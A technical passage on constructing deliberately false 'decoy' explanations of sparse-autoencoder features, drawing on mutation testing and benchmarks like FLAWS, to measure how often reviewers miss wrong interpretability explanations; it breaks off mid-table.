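Paraphrasing explanations made little difference to their simulation and detection scores. This is reassuring because decoys often differ from the true explanation by only a few words. If rewording alone changed the scores, a decoy's low score might reflect awkward phrasing rather than a false claim. Fuzzing scores did change with the wording, so they are a poor choice for confirming that a decoy is false.

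The study used one scorer and only 100 to 267 features per condition. It also didn't test whether a true explanation consistently outscores a false one for the same feature. The difference between their scores is probably more stable than the scores themselves, provided both explanations are tested on the same passages, because an unusual passage affects both. But small samples can still mislead. Chen compared the explanations that Neuronpedia had stored for each of the 49 features, with only about ten passages per feature, and the best explanation differed between two halves of the same data for 25–31% of features.

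### An acceptance rule

None of these studies sets a threshold for decoys, so the numbers here are suggestions. The experimenter scores the decoy and the true explanation on the same held-out natural passages, using IoU or another metric that passes both of Oikarinen's tests. The decoy counts as false if the 95% confidence interval for the gap between the two scores, true explanation minus decoy, lies entirely above 0.3, and this holds for three separate draws of passages and for a paraphrase of each explanation.

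In the invented example, the gap between the truth and "month names" is 0.55, with an interval of about 0.41 to 0.68 if we treat the two scores as independent, so "month names" qualifies on that draw. Suppose that "dates in legal documents" fits 60 passages, of which 39 are active. Its IoU is 0.64, only 0.14 below the truth's, and the interval for that gap includes zero, so it doesn't qualify. This is consistent with the earlier concern that a reviewer could reasonably accept it.

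A decoy should also fail on negatives that resemble positives, such as inactive passages that contain a month name in the case of the month feature. If an experimenter tests the 40 active passages against 40 of these, the balanced accuracy of "month names" falls from 0.91 to 0.48, while the true explanation still scores about 0.93. Even balanced accuracy can then detect that "month names" is too broad.

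Genuine explanations also score lower on hard negatives, so an absolute pass mark from an ordinary test won't apply. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* measured this with AUROC, the probability that the scorer rates an active passage above an inactive one (0.5 is chance). For randomly chosen features of Gemma-2-9B, the average AUROC fell from 0.833 with random negatives to 0.675 with harder ones. Many of those explanations were presumably too broad, though the scorers may also have struggled with close cases.

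Each reviewer's set should include several passages that contradict the decoy. In the example, nearly every active passage fits the decoy "month names", so only inactive passages can show that it is false. A reviewer who sees five random inactive passages has a 51% chance of seeing none that contradicts it. If that happens and the reviewer accepts the decoy, the reason is the lack of evidence against it.

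### Partly true decoys

When a decoy's gap is too small or too uncertain to pass automatically, people should decide whether a careful reviewer with the available evidence would be right to reject the explanation. They can write their own test passages, including ones that don't fit the explanation but might activate the feature, and ones that fit it but might not activate the feature. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) used both kinds to examine a feature that is strongly active on passages of step-by-step problem solving. The feature was equally active on plain descriptions of objects that used words such as "cube" and "rectangle", and inactive on paraphrases of its own top examples. It responded to vocabulary that is common in reasoning, so a label such as "reasoning" would be false.

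A single counterexample is not enough, though, because a feature can fail to activate on some text that fits even its best short description. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new passages resembling each feature's activating examples and counted how many activated it. Of 10,000 features from a large sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, 2,061 were suitable for testing. Among the 1,347 with automatic interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 activated on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. If the month feature failed to activate on an arbitrary half of the months in contracts, "names of months in legal documents" would look too broad even though no better short description existed.

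The human check in that study is a good model for adjudication. Annotators saw several activating examples and one new passage, and rated how closely the passage resembled the examples. They didn't know whether the passage was another real activating example, a written passage that had failed to activate the feature, or a passage written for a different feature. They rated 79% of the failed passages "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of the real ones, so poorly written passages rarely caused the failures. They rated every passage from a different feature "unrelated" or "weakly related", which shows that they were paying attention.

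Adjudicators of decoys could work the same way, with the true explanation and an obviously false one mixed in with the uncertain cases. If two adjudicators still disagree after discussion, the experimenter should drop the decoy, because writing another takes little effort and a partly true decoy makes the miss rate hard to interpret.

### Checking the true controls

The explanations used as true controls need the same scrutiny. If 5 of 50 controls are wrong, a perfect reviewer will reject those five and appear to have a false alarm rate of 10%. A wrong control also makes the gap between it and its decoy meaningless, because the decoy may be no worse.

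Common filters are too lenient for this purpose. *Activation Oracles* (2025) kept explanations with detection scores above 80%, about 15,000 of every 20,000, and used them as high-quality training data. "Month names", with a balanced accuracy of 0.91, would pass such a filter. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a stricter two-stage filter. A language model first checks the explanation against each activating example, then rejects vague explanations and features that mix unrelated meanings. It also discounts examples that only share a topic. But the model is given only activating examples, so "month names" would probably pass this filter too. Existing labels on Neuronpedia aren't safe controls either, since *SAEExplainer* found a web-development label on a Dart feature.

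A control should have an IoU of at least about 0.7 on natural passages, perform well on hard negatives, and remain the best explanation after two people have tried to write a better one. It is also useful to compare it with other explainers' suggestions. Kim and colleagues note that different explainers often give contradictory explanations of the same feature and that metrics can give conflicting assessments of the same explanation. If another explanation scores clearly higher, the original shouldn't serve as a control.

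This standard will exclude many features. An explanation with a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50, the averages measured for GPT-4's neuron explanations in 2023, has an IoU of 0.39. The features that remain will be simpler than average, and so will the decoys made for them. Reviewers may therefore do better on the test than in ordinary work, and the experimenter should report how many features the standard excluded.

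Features with no coherent pattern need a different rule because they have no true explanation to compare with. A confident label on such a feature can count as false if its IoU is low, say below 0.2, and if several explainers and two human auditors all fail to find a description that scores much higher. This is weaker evidence than a large gap because someone may still find a pattern, so the experimenter should report results for these decoys separately.

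## Altering a correct explanation

The most direct way to make a decoy is to take an explanation that has passed the checks for true controls and change one part of it. The result stays close to the feature, as most explainer mistakes do, and the experimenter knows exactly what is wrong with it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a verified explanation, such as "names of months in legal documents".
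2. Split it into its trigger (what the feature is active on), the context in which the trigger must occur, and any exceptions. Here the trigger is the name of a month, the context is a legal document, and there are no exceptions.
3. Apply one edit from a fixed list and record which one it was.
4. Reword the result so that it reads like the explainer's other sentences, without adding or removing a claim.
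5. Run the falsity check from the previous section, and discard the decoy if it doesn't pass.

The rewording needs care because readers treat every detail as a claim. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave 24 AI experts descriptions of features and asked them to write phrases that would activate each feature, plus a similar phrase that would not. One feature was active on variants of "expected to". Its description added that the phrase indicates anticipation, so one participant offered "He does not know meaning of the phrase expected to" as a phrase that would not activate the feature, but it did so strongly. A stray detail like this gives a decoy a second error that the experimenter has not recorded.

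### The edits

| Edit | Decoy for the month feature | Genuine error that it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the trigger | "January and February in legal documents" | Too narrow, because the explainer saw only some of the activating text |
| Widen the trigger | "References to time in legal documents" | Too broad, as when "Hates" became third-person singular verbs |
| Drop the context | "Names of months" | Missed context, as with "belt" |
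| Replace the context with one that often accompanies it | "Names of months in passages about payments" | Wrong association, as when a feature for words like "cube" looks like a feature for reasoning |
| Turn a wording pattern into a topic | "Contract terms and deadlines" | Missed Syntax, as when "rather than…" became technical terms |
| Confuse what activates the feature with what it promotes | "Years in legal documents" | An effect on the output, reported as the trigger |

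The widened trigger is broader than "dates in legal documents", which was too close to true to pass the falsity check. Replacing the context can cause the same problem. If almost every contract in the text collection mentions money, few passages will contradict "names of months in passages about payments", and the experimenter will have to choose a context less closely associated with contracts. The table leaves out added exceptions such as "except May", which reviewers often couldn't check.

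The last edit in the table assumes that the month feature makes a year more likely as the model's next word, which would be natural after "the 3rd day of March". Most activating passages would then contain a year, so "years in legal documents" would seem nearly correct if the experimenter checked only whether whole passages fit. The experimenter has to check individual tokens instead. In "March 2019", the decoy predicts activity on "2019", but the feature is active on "March". A genuine error of this kind could arise with EleutherAI's feature that promotes "her" and "she", if an explainer reported those words as the ones the feature responds to. It is unclear how often this happens, and DECODE has no category for it, so there is little basis for deciding how many such decoys to include.

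### Making edits exact

Changes between two ordinary sentences are often hard to count. "Month names in contracts" differs from "names of months in legal documents" in most of its words, but arguably in only one claim. Boggust and colleagues offer a way to avoid this problem with semantic regexes, a small formal language for describing features. They developed it by examining thousands of features on Neuronpedia.

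The language has three basic elements. A symbol matches an exact string, a lexeme matches all forms of a word, and a field matches anything in a category of meaning. `[:symbol color:]` matches only "color", `[:lexeme color:]` also matches "colors" and "coloring", and `[:field color:]` matches "red" and "blue". These elements can follow one another in sequence, stand as alternatives separated by a vertical bar, or be optional. A context modifier restricts a pattern to one kind of text. The month feature would be:

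`@{:context legal documents:}([:field month:])`

Each edit is now a definite operation. Dropping the context means deleting the modifier, and narrowing the trigger means replacing `[:field month:]` with `[:symbol January:]|[:symbol February:]`. The same notation can describe genuine errors. The "Hates" error replaced a symbol with a field, and the "belt" error kept only the last element of a three-part sequence, roughly `[:symbol under:][:field possessive:][:symbol belt:]`. An experimenter can therefore count the changes in each genuine error and build decoys with similar numbers of changes.

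Boggust and colleagues also use the notation to describe a feature with two unrelated meanings, as `[:field clothing:]|[:field Ernest:]`. Deleting one alternative produces an explanation that is right about one meaning but omits the other, which is a common genuine error.

The restricted language seems to reduce accuracy very little, since semantic regexes scored about as well as ordinary descriptions on 100 features per layer from three sparse autoencoders. They were also more consistent. Given different random samples of the same feature's activating examples, the explainer produced identical semantic regexes 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for two methods that produce ordinary sentences. But two semantic regexes for the same feature still usually differ, so a count of the changes between them may include differences in notation. It is safer for one person to write both the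 true explanation and the error as semantic regexes, following the same conventions, before counting.

Reviewers should still see ordinary sentences, because explainers normally write those. Translating a semantic regex word for word can also mislead reviewers. For example, `[:field musician:]` describes a feature active on the names of famous musicians, but it wrongly suggests that "guitarist" would activate the feature too.

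The available edits depend on the feature. If a feature is active on a single word in any text, its explanation has no context to remove. In the three autoencoders, descriptions had more elements on average in the later layers than in the early ones. A set of decoys made mostly from early layers will therefore contain few missed contexts, however common they are among genuine errors.

### Edits that leave the meaning intact

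Software engineers have used a similar method, mutation testing, for decades. They make a small change to a working program, such as replacing `<` with `>=`, and run the program's tests on the changed version, called a mutant. A test that gives a different result "kills" the mutant. If no test kills it, the tests have a gap. A decoy corresponds to the mutant, and the passages that a reviewer could check correspond to the tests. The results on mutants below all concern software, and nobody seems to have repeated them with explanations.

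An equivalent mutant has different code from the original program but behaves the same. No test can tell the two apart, and no general procedure can identify every equivalent mutant. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad et al., 2026) cites estimates that 5–20% of mutants are equivalent. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (Wang, Chen et al., 2024) reports lower rates from random samples checked by hand, 2.0% for a rule-based tool called Major and 3.1% for mutants written by GPT-4o.

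An altered explanation can also be equivalent to the original. For example, `@{:context Germany:}([:symbol German:])` is a needlessly long description from Boggust and colleagues, and deleting its context changes nothing that matters. Kiele and colleagues count a mutant as equivalent if it misbehaves only on inputs that the program's specification rules out. Similarly, the words "written in English" make no difference in "names of months in legal documents written in English" if the text collection is entirely in English.

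The rates for programs probably understate the problem for explanations. A single failing test proves that a mutant isn't equivalent, but a single contradicting passage isn't enough for an edit to pass the falsity check, so the check will reject many edits that a software engineer would keep.

An edit that no passage contradicts may still be false. Kiele and colleagues examined 65 mutants that had survived both a small set of tests and a much larger one. Only 9 were equivalent to the original program, while 49 contained real faults that both sets had missed and 7 depended on how one read an ambiguous specification. One person classified all 65, so the exact split is uncertain. Whether an uncontradicted edit is true or false, it is unsuitable as a decoy unless someone can find or write passages that expose an error.

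### Comparing what two errors get wrong

Researchers have also asked whether mutants resemble real bugs. They start from a bug that programmers have fixed, make mutants of the fixed version, and compare the tests that fail on each mutant with those that fail on the original bug. A mutant is coupled to the bug if at least one test fails on both.

Coupling is a weak requirement, because two faults may share one failing test and differ on fifty others. The Ochiai coefficient measures how far the two sets of failing tests overlap. For explanations, let E_d be the set of passages that the decoy mispredicts and E_g the set that a genuine error mispredicts. Then

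Ochiai = |E_d ∩ E_g| / √(|E_d| × |E_g|)

The coefficient is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they share no passages. Both sets should exclude passages that the true explanation also gets wrong, just as a test that fails on the correct program can't be used to evaluate a mutant.

Suppose an explainer had described the month feature as "dates", and in the invented sample of 1,000 passages this description mispredicts 144 that the true explanation gets right. The decoy "names of months" mispredicts 116 such passages, mostly from sources like diaries and news. If 100 passages are in both sets, the coefficient is 100 / √(116 × 144), or about 0.77. The decoy "January and February in legal documents" mispredicts 30 passages, all about other months in contracts. "Dates" gets those right, so the coefficient is 0. Both decoys are false, but only "names of months" shares errors with the explainer's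 description.

This comparison needs a genuine error and a correct explanation of the same feature. The reference set can supply both, because its auditors write their own descriptions. Once the auditors' description has passed the checks, the experimenter can edit it and compare the result with the explainer's actual mistake, much like planting mutants in the fixed version of a program.

The coefficient depends on which passages are in the sample, so including hard negatives would change it. It also doesn't measure how the explanations read. For example, "references to time" might mispredict much the same passages as "dates" but make a reviewer more suspicious because it is vaguer.

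### How realistic planted faults are

Mutants vary widely in how closely they resemble real bugs. Wang and colleagues planted them in the corrected code for 851 real Java bugs, using rule-based tools and several language-model methods. The three language-model methods in this table all used DeepSeek-V3.

| Method | Mutants one edit from the original | Mutants coupled to the real bug | Average Ochiai coefficient |
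|---|---|---|---|
| Major (fixed rules) | 69.2% | 38.9% | 0.355 |
| BugFarm | 38.3% | 48.0% | 0.179 |
| LLMorpheus | 53.9% | 52.0% | 0.260 |
| LLMut | 46.1% | 50.8% | 0.598 |

LLMorpheus has the highest coupling rate in the table but less than half of LLMut's Ochiai coefficient, so an experimenter who measured only coupling would wrongly rank LLMorpheus as more realistic than LLMut. LLMut's prompt includes six examples of real bugs and their fixes, which may explain part of its advantage, although the prompts also differ in other ways.

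Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) extended this idea in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*. For each piece of code, their method finds the most similar cases among 130,000 real bugs and shows them to the model as examples. It also divides long functions into parts and trains the model on mutants that are coupled to real bugs. The average Ochiai coefficient rose from 0.256 with LLMut to 0.384, but this gain can't be attributed to the lookup alone because the method also included the other two changes.

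Absolute values of the coefficient don't transfer between studies. LLMut with GPT-4o averaged 0.562 in the 2024 study, but only 0.104 and 0.038 on the two bug collections in the 2026 study, where it also produced far fewer mutants than requested. A threshold taken from software, such as 0.5, would therefore be a poor test of whether a decoy is realistic. The coefficient is more useful for comparing several ways of making decoys on the same features and passages.

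For explanations, the equivalent of looking up similar bugs would be to choose edits based on the reference set. If the explainer tends to mistake wording patterns for topics when explaining function-word features, decoys for those features should contain that error more often than the other errors in the table.

The closest evidence about AI systems comes from *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025), which collected 86 reproducible faults from neural network projects, 19 in the training data and 67 in the training code, and compared two ways of planting faults. The first changes the data or code before training, for instance by mislabelling some examples or lowering the learning rate. The second alters the trained network, such as by adding noise to its weights or swapping two neurons.

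Training involves chance, so the researchers trained each model five times. For every test input, they recorded the share of runs in which the correct version classified it properly and the faulty one did not. If p_m is this share for a mutant and p_f the share for the real fault, two measures follow, with the sums taken over all test inputs:

- Coupling strength = Σ min(p_m, p_f) / Σ p_m
- Intersection over union = Σ min(p_m, p_f) / Σ max(p_m, p_f)

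Coupling strength is high if the mutant's failures lie mostly within the real fault's failures, even if the mutant reproduces only a small part of them. Intersection over union also penalises the failures that the mutant misses. Both formulas would suit explanations that several judges check, with p as the share of judges who mispredict a passage using the explanation.

Faults planted before training were more realistic. They had the highest median coupling strength for 56 of the 86 real faults and the highest median intersection over union for 64. Ahmed and colleagues awarded ties to this method, which inflates the counts slightly, but statistical tests on the medians supported the same conclusion. Still, the faults were only modestly realistic. For most types of change before training, median coupling strength was above 0.5, but median intersection over union ranged only from about 0.15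 to 0.25. The typical planted fault caused some, but not most, of the real fault's failures. Faults in the training data were the hardest to imitate.

Editing a finished explanation is like altering a trained network. The equivalent of planting a fault before training would be to change what the explainer is given. For example, an experimenter could show it only leases, so that it describes the month feature as being about leases. The analogy is loose, but it suggests that this method would produce more realistic errors. The experimenter would lose control over which error appears, and would still have to confirm that the explanation is false.

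### Conspicuous edits and combinations

A single edit can be too easy to notice. An edited explanation such as "January and February in legal documents" is oddly specific, and a reviewer can reject it after seeing one activating example that contains "September". One remedy is to look at the activating examples the reviewer will see and use only edits that fit all of them.

Kiele and colleagues tested a similar remedy on 164 small programming problems. They asked language models to introduce a fault that would pass a short list of tests but fail a longer, hidden one. The best model succeeded on 144 problems when it could read the short list and on 20 when it couldn't. A rule-based tool succeeded with 4.4% of its mutants. A decoy explanation should similarly fit the activating examples, but the reviewer's inactive passages must contradict it, or the test becomes unfair. "Names of months" meets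 both conditions if the activating examples are all contracts and the inactive passages include a few diary entries that mention months.

A single edit also leaves the rest of the explanation correct, which may be unrealistic. *Efficiently Finding Higher-Order Mutants* (Wong, Meinicke and colleagues, 2020) cites two studies in which more than 70% and more than 50% of real bugs involved more than two places in the code. Ahmed and colleagues note that real faults in neural networks often combine several problems, but each fault they planted had only one.

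Combining edits usually doesn't make a fault harder to catch, because a test that catches one of the edits usually catches the combination. Wong and colleagues looked for exceptions, which they call strongly subsuming mutants. At least one test catches such a mutant, and every test that does would also catch each of its edits alone. In their example, replacing `==` with `!=` sends a program down the wrong branch, and replacing `<` with `>=` reverses the answer it gives there. Two of three tests catch each edit alone, but only one catches both together, because the edits partly cancel out. Most of the strongly subsuming mutants they found combined fewer than four edits, usually within the same function or class.

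Edits to explanations can also partly cancel out when one widens the claim and another narrows it. "Names of months", with the context dropped, is wrong on 116 passages in the invented sample. Suppose the experimenter also narrows the trigger to months that follow a day number, as in "3 March". If half of those 116 passages no longer fit, and the narrower trigger misses 4 contract passages that the true explanation covers, the combined decoy is wrong on 62. It isn't strongly subsuming, because each of the 62 passages contradicts only one of the edits, but it is harder to refute than "names of months" alone. It is still clearly false, with an intersection over union of about 0.33, compared with 0.78 for the true explanation. The narrower trigger alone would have been too close to the truth to use as a decoy.

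The software results are a reason not to add edits for their own sake. BugFarm has the smallest share of one-edit mutants in the table above and also the lowest Ochiai coefficient, about half that of Major, which mostly makes single edits. It would be sensible to combine edits only where the explainer makes those mistakes together in the reference set, and to test whether combining them raises the coefficient.

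### Features that editing cannot reach

Every edit must start from a verified explanation, so the method can't be used on features with no coherent pattern. It also works poorly on features with many meanings. Boggust and colleagues show a semantic regex for one such feature that lists "by", an opening bracket, "last", "then" and other unrelated strings as alternatives. Deleting one item from such a list hardly makes it less accurate, and no reviewer would mistake the result for an ordinary explanation.

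The selection affects the miss rate even among features with a clear pattern. Suppose reviewers miss 20% of wrong explanations on simple features and 50% on complicated ones, and genuine errors are evenly divided between the two. The true miss rate is then 35%. If 90% of the verified explanations are for simple features, decoys made from them will give a miss rate of 23%, even if every decoy perfectly imitates a genuine error on its feature. Reporting results separately by the number of elements in the true explanation would reveal the difference, provided there are enough complicated features to estimate their miss rate.

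## Having a separate model write a wrong explanation

A language model can write decoys that no fixed list of edits would produce, such as "words that say when an obligation begins or ends" for the month feature. An experimenter can show a writer model the true explanation and ask for a plausible false one of a given type. Alternatively, the experimenter can give an explainer poor evidence, ask for an ordinary explanation, and keep it if it is wrong. The second method should produce more realistic mistakes, but much of its output will be unusable.

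### Mistakes from poor evidence

An explainer shown only a few leases describes what they have in common, as it would in ordinary use. Its mistake fits the passages it was shown and is written in its usual style. A model given the true explanation has to alter it to make it wrong, so its errors depend on what it rates as a plausible mistake. Faults planted before training had the same advantage over changes to a finished network.

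Different gaps in the evidence should lead to different mistakes:

| What the explainer sees | Likely mistake | Possible result for the month feature |
|---|---|---|
| Passages from one domain | Too narrow | "Names of months in leases" |
| Only the strongest activations | One use described, others omitted | "Months in the opening lines of contracts" |
| Three or four passages | A chance association | "Names of months in passages about payments" |
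| A few tokens around the active one | Missed context | "Names of months" |

Short contexts already occur in practice. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which studies features from a relative of the sparse autoencoder, shows only five tokens on either side of the active one. An explainer that saw only "the 3rd day of March 2019" could hardly tell that the passage comes from a contract. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, the explainer reads up to 32 preceding tokens, so it should miss the context less often.

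An explainer given poorer evidence makes more mistakes, but they are easier to catch. A reviewer who sees a normal range of examples can reject "names of months in leases" after reading one employment contract. Genuine errors are harder to notice because the reviewer's evidence often has the same gaps as the explainer's. If reviewers mainly see strong activations, showing the explainer only strong activations is therefore probably the most realistic option.

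The main drawback is low yield. If one in ten explanations written from poor evidence passes the falsity check, 50 decoys require 500 explanations, all of which need scoring. In *Massive Activations*, the explainer also uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, so the same passages produce the same explanation every time and each new attempt needs a new selection of passages. The experimenter also can't request a set mix of errors, such as 20 missed contexts and 10 wrong associations, and can only sort what the explainer produces.

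One advantage is that the method works on features with no coherent pattern, where there is no true explanation to show a writer.

Nobody seems to have compared decoys written from poor evidence with decoys written on request. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a rough comparison using questions about pictures. Its benchmark contains 96 wrong answers that GPT-5.4 mini gave while trying to answer correctly, and 70 that it gave when asked for a plausible wrong answer. Fourteen models judged the answers and, on average, rejected 42% of the genuine errors and 84% of the deliberate ones. The difficulty of the questions may explain most of this gap, because the deliberate errors all concerned easy questions. The judges could answer 93% of these questions themselves, compared with 52% of the questions in the main set.

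### What to tell the writer model

A writer that produces decoys on request needs more than the true explanation. It should also see the activating examples and inactive passages that the reviewer will see, a definition of the error type, three or four worked examples of that error, and some of the explainer's ordinary sentences. It should not see the passages reserved for the falsity check. A prompt for the month feature might read:

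> The correct explanation of this feature is "names of months in legal documents". Write five wrong explanations that each make the mistake of leaving out the context in which the feature is active. Each must fit all the activating examples below and conflict with at least two of the inactive passages. Follow the worked examples, which show mistakes that a real explainer made. Do not paraphrase the correct explanation or add details that the mistake does not require. Write each explanation as one sentence in the style of the samples, then list the passages that conflict with it.

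The prompt's requirements depend on the error type. If an explanation's only fault is being too narrow, no inactive passage can contradict it, so the prompt should instead require that it conflict with some of the activating examples.

The worked examples should come from the reference set, and each should give the auditors' description, the explainer's wrong explanation and the passages that show it is wrong. One example could pair the description "the word 'Hates' in film titles" with the wrong explanation "third-person singular verbs". The experimenter should keep part of the reference set out of the worked examples and use it for later comparison, because decoys that copy particular errors will resemble those errors.

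In *FRED*, Tan, Huang and Wu (2025) used a similar method to plant errors in answers to questions about company finances. They defined six types of error, varied the worked examples in their prompts, and drew error types at random to keep any one type from dominating. Even so, 31% of the errors in the finished dataset were wrong dates or periods, and only 8% were wrong relations, such as "decreased" for "increased". Perhaps financial answers contain more dates to change. For decoys, this means counting the error types that remain after all the checks rather than relying on the numbers requested.

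Tan and colleagues tested six models as writers on ten examples and found that some labelled an error with the wrong type. Each model also made between one and seven faults that no automatic step could repair. In most of these, the model had changed more of the text than it recorded. A person or another model should therefore identify the error in each decoy without seeing the request, and the experimenter should discard decoys with an unintended second error.

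### Prompts for "hard negatives"

Multiple-choice tests pose a similar problem, because their wrong options have to be tempting but false. He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, needed wrong options for photographs and questions from blind and low-vision people, a dataset that has no answer choices. They gave GPT-4o the photograph, the question and the correct answers, and asked for three "hard negatives" of one to three words each. The prompt has three requirements:

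- The answer must be incorrect, and not a synonym or close grammatical variant of a correct answer. If the answer is "bike", for instance, the model must not offer "bicycle".
- It should ideally refer to something else in the picture, or to something common in that setting.
- It should be a reasonable guess for a model that didn't pay full attention.

The researchers tested the prompt on 500 questions from another dataset that already had wrong options. The new options were closer in meaning to the correct answers than the original ones were, with an average cosine similarity of 0.468 compared with 0.424. They also made the task harder. A score designed to separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones worked only about half as well with the new options.

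However, some of the new options may not be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the correct answer is "frosting", and the generated options include "buttercream", which is a kind of frosting, where the original ones were "polish", "paint" and "varnish". In another, the correct answer is "room" and one generated option is "living room". The prompt's ban on synonyms didn't exclude more specific versions of the correct answer. A writer of decoys could make the same mistake by offering "month names in contracts" when the true explanation is "names of months in legal documents", since the decoy is narrower but perhaps not by enough to be false.

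Answers marked wrong are particularly likely to be valid when the explanations given for them are convincing. He and colleagues also had an expert inspect answers that were incorrect according to the dataset but whose explanations matched the photograph well. Of 20 such answers from GPT-4o, 12 were valid. In one case the model had answered "downtown Toronto" where the dataset's answer was something like "tall buildings". For two weaker models, 5 and 3 out of 20 were valid. An experimenter who picks the most plausible of five candidate decoys may therefore pick the one that is true.

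### FLAWS

The most fully documented pipeline of this kind, *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), plants errors in scientific papers. It started with 623 machine learning papers accepted at a 2025 conference. A model read the source of each paper and listed its main falsifiable claims. For each claim, the model altered one or more passages so that the paper no longer supported the claim.

The model is instructed to introduce a conceptual error that resembles a genuine mistake by the paper's authors. The altered paper must stay coherent, and neighbouring sentences must not contradict each other outright. A master's student who hasn't read the paper in depth should not find the error easily, but it must be detectable from the text alone. The model returns the original passage, the altered one and a description of the error.

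One of the altered papers studies reviewers who collude to get assigned each other's papers. In the original, a reviewer's bid for a paper doubles the score that decides the assignment, while in the altered version it adds only 0.1. For a paper with a text similarity of 0.52, the average in one dataset, a bid raises the score from 0.26 to 0.52 in the original but only to 0.36 in the altered version. With the smaller increase, the claim that colluders can get up to 30% of their target papers is hard to believe. It is debatable whether a reader could be certain of this without rerunning the experiment, and "except May" has the same problem.

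Two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5, each wrote errors for all the papers. Xi and colleagues then filtered them in several steps:

| Errors remaining | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Written | 4,025 | 9,154 |
| After the writer model checked that they were valid | 4,008 | 9,105 |
| After it removed those it considered too easy | 3,373 | 1,722 |
| After software matched each passage to the source | 2,971 | 1,358 |
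| After the writer model tried to find them and failed | 1,560 | 632 |
| After the altered paper compiled | 1,287 | 468 |
| After a random choice of one error per paper | 448 | 265 |

This produced 713 pairs of a paper and an error. Five models then searched the papers for serious errors, and each could return up to ten passages. GPT 5 did best, finding 39.1% of the planted errors within ten guesses and 9.0% with its first. These are 2025 models, and the numbers are low partly because the filters removed every error that its own writer had found.

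The validity check was too lenient. It removed fewer than 1% of the errors, but when people examined 59 errors from each writer model, they judged 10% of Gemini's and 3% of GPT 5's invalid. The invalid errors mostly restated an assumption or limitation already in the paper. A writer model's assessment that its decoy is false is similarly weak evidence and can't replace the acceptance rule based on held-out passages.

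The difficulty filters are even less suitable for copying directly. Both models were told to remove errors that a model would find more than about 20% of the time, but GPT 5 discarded 81% of its valid errors as too easy, while Gemini discarded 16%. Either GPT 5 wrote much easier errors or the two models applied the threshold very differently. The filters also changed the mix of error types. Implementation errors fell from 24% of GPT 5's valid errors to 6% of those in the final set.

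A strict difficulty filter also increases the share of decoys that are accidentally true. Suppose 5 of 100 candidates are true. If the filter keeps those 5 and removes 80% of the false ones because a model rejects them, 5 of the remaining 24 are true. The falsity check should therefore come after the filter, or at least be repeated on the remaining candidates with new passages.

FLAWS is a benchmark, so its errors are meant to be hard, but a filter for decoys should remove only the trivial decoys. For example, a small model could read each candidate beside five activating examples, and the experimenter could discard those it rejects with high confidence. The experimenter should also run the filter on the confirmed errors in the reference set, because a filter that rejects many of them is too strict. If several candidates for a feature pass every check, choosing one at random, as in FLAWS,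 avoids favouring the hardest.

In FLAWS, Xi and colleagues prompted for genuine-looking mistakes, but they checked only that the errors were valid and hard to find. They didn't compare them with real errors by researchers.

### Which models should write the decoys

If a model can easily find errors that it wrote itself, decoys by the same model will make a model reviewer look too good. The FLAWS results give the share of errors that each model found within ten guesses:

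| Model searching for errors | Errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Errors by GPT 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.4% (its own) | 13.6% |
| GPT 5 | 44.0% | 30.9% (its own) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.0% | 15.5% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 39.3% | 28.3% |
| Grok 4 | 25.9% | 19.2% |

Every model found more of Gemini's errors than of GPT 5's. The gap was 9.8 percentage points for Gemini, 13.1 for GPT 5, and between 6.7 and 11.0 for the three models that wrote no errors. So there is no sign that either Gemini or GPT 5 was especially good at finding its own errors.

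This isn't a clean test, though, because the last difficulty filter had already removed the errors that each writer could find in its own decoys. Before that filter, Gemini found 47% of its own errors and GPT 5 found 53%, but neither searched for the other's. The two models later found 23% and 31% of the errors they had missed during filtering. The later search used a different prompt and a more lenient rule for counting an error as found, but chance probably contributed too. A better test would have two models write decoys and review both sets without a difficulty filter.

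Until someone does this, the writer and the model reviewer should be different models. If one model did both jobs, its habits could bias the miss rate in either direction. It might recognise its own phrasing, or it might accept a false explanation for the same reasons that the explanation seemed plausible when it wrote it. A reviewer also must not filter the decoys for its own test, because a set containing only decoys it failed to catch can't be used to measure its real miss rate. Xi and colleagues took a similar precaution by leaving out each model's results on its own errors when they ranked the models.

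The case for having a model other than the explainer write the decoys is weaker. When asked for a decoy, the explainer can only produce errors that it recognises as errors, whereas its genuine mistakes are explanations it offered as correct. Another model may be better at imagining such mistakes, especially if it is given worked examples. But it may also write in a different style, and reviewers may learn to spot its decoys by their phrasing.

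One way to reduce this drawback is to give the writer the sample answers from the explainer's prompt. The prompt in *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* includes three, one of which is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment." The writer should also have the same limits as the explainer, such as one sentence and 120 tokens in *Massive Activations*. A stronger remedy is to have the explainer reword every decoy and every genuine explanation in the test. The decoys and the true controls would then need checking again in their final form.

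Using several writers makes the results depend less on one model's habits, which is why Tan and colleagues used three. Comparing the writers also shows how much the miss rate depends on which one wrote the decoys. In FLAWS, all five models had more trouble finding GPT 5's errors, perhaps because GPT 5 wrote subtler errors or because it filtered them more strictly. If reviewers miss 20% of one writer's decoys and 45% of another's, the average is a poor estimate of how many genuine errors they miss, and the experimenter should report the two rates separately.

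### Whether a decoy should carry a rationale

Some tools may show a reviewer a rationale alongside each explanation, a short argument for why the explanation fits the examples. Cai and colleagues tested how such arguments affect judgements of answers to questions about pictures. They kept the picture, question and answer the same and changed only the attached text. The table gives the averages for 14 model judges.

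| Attached text | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain rationale, written afterwards | 29.7% | 12.6% |
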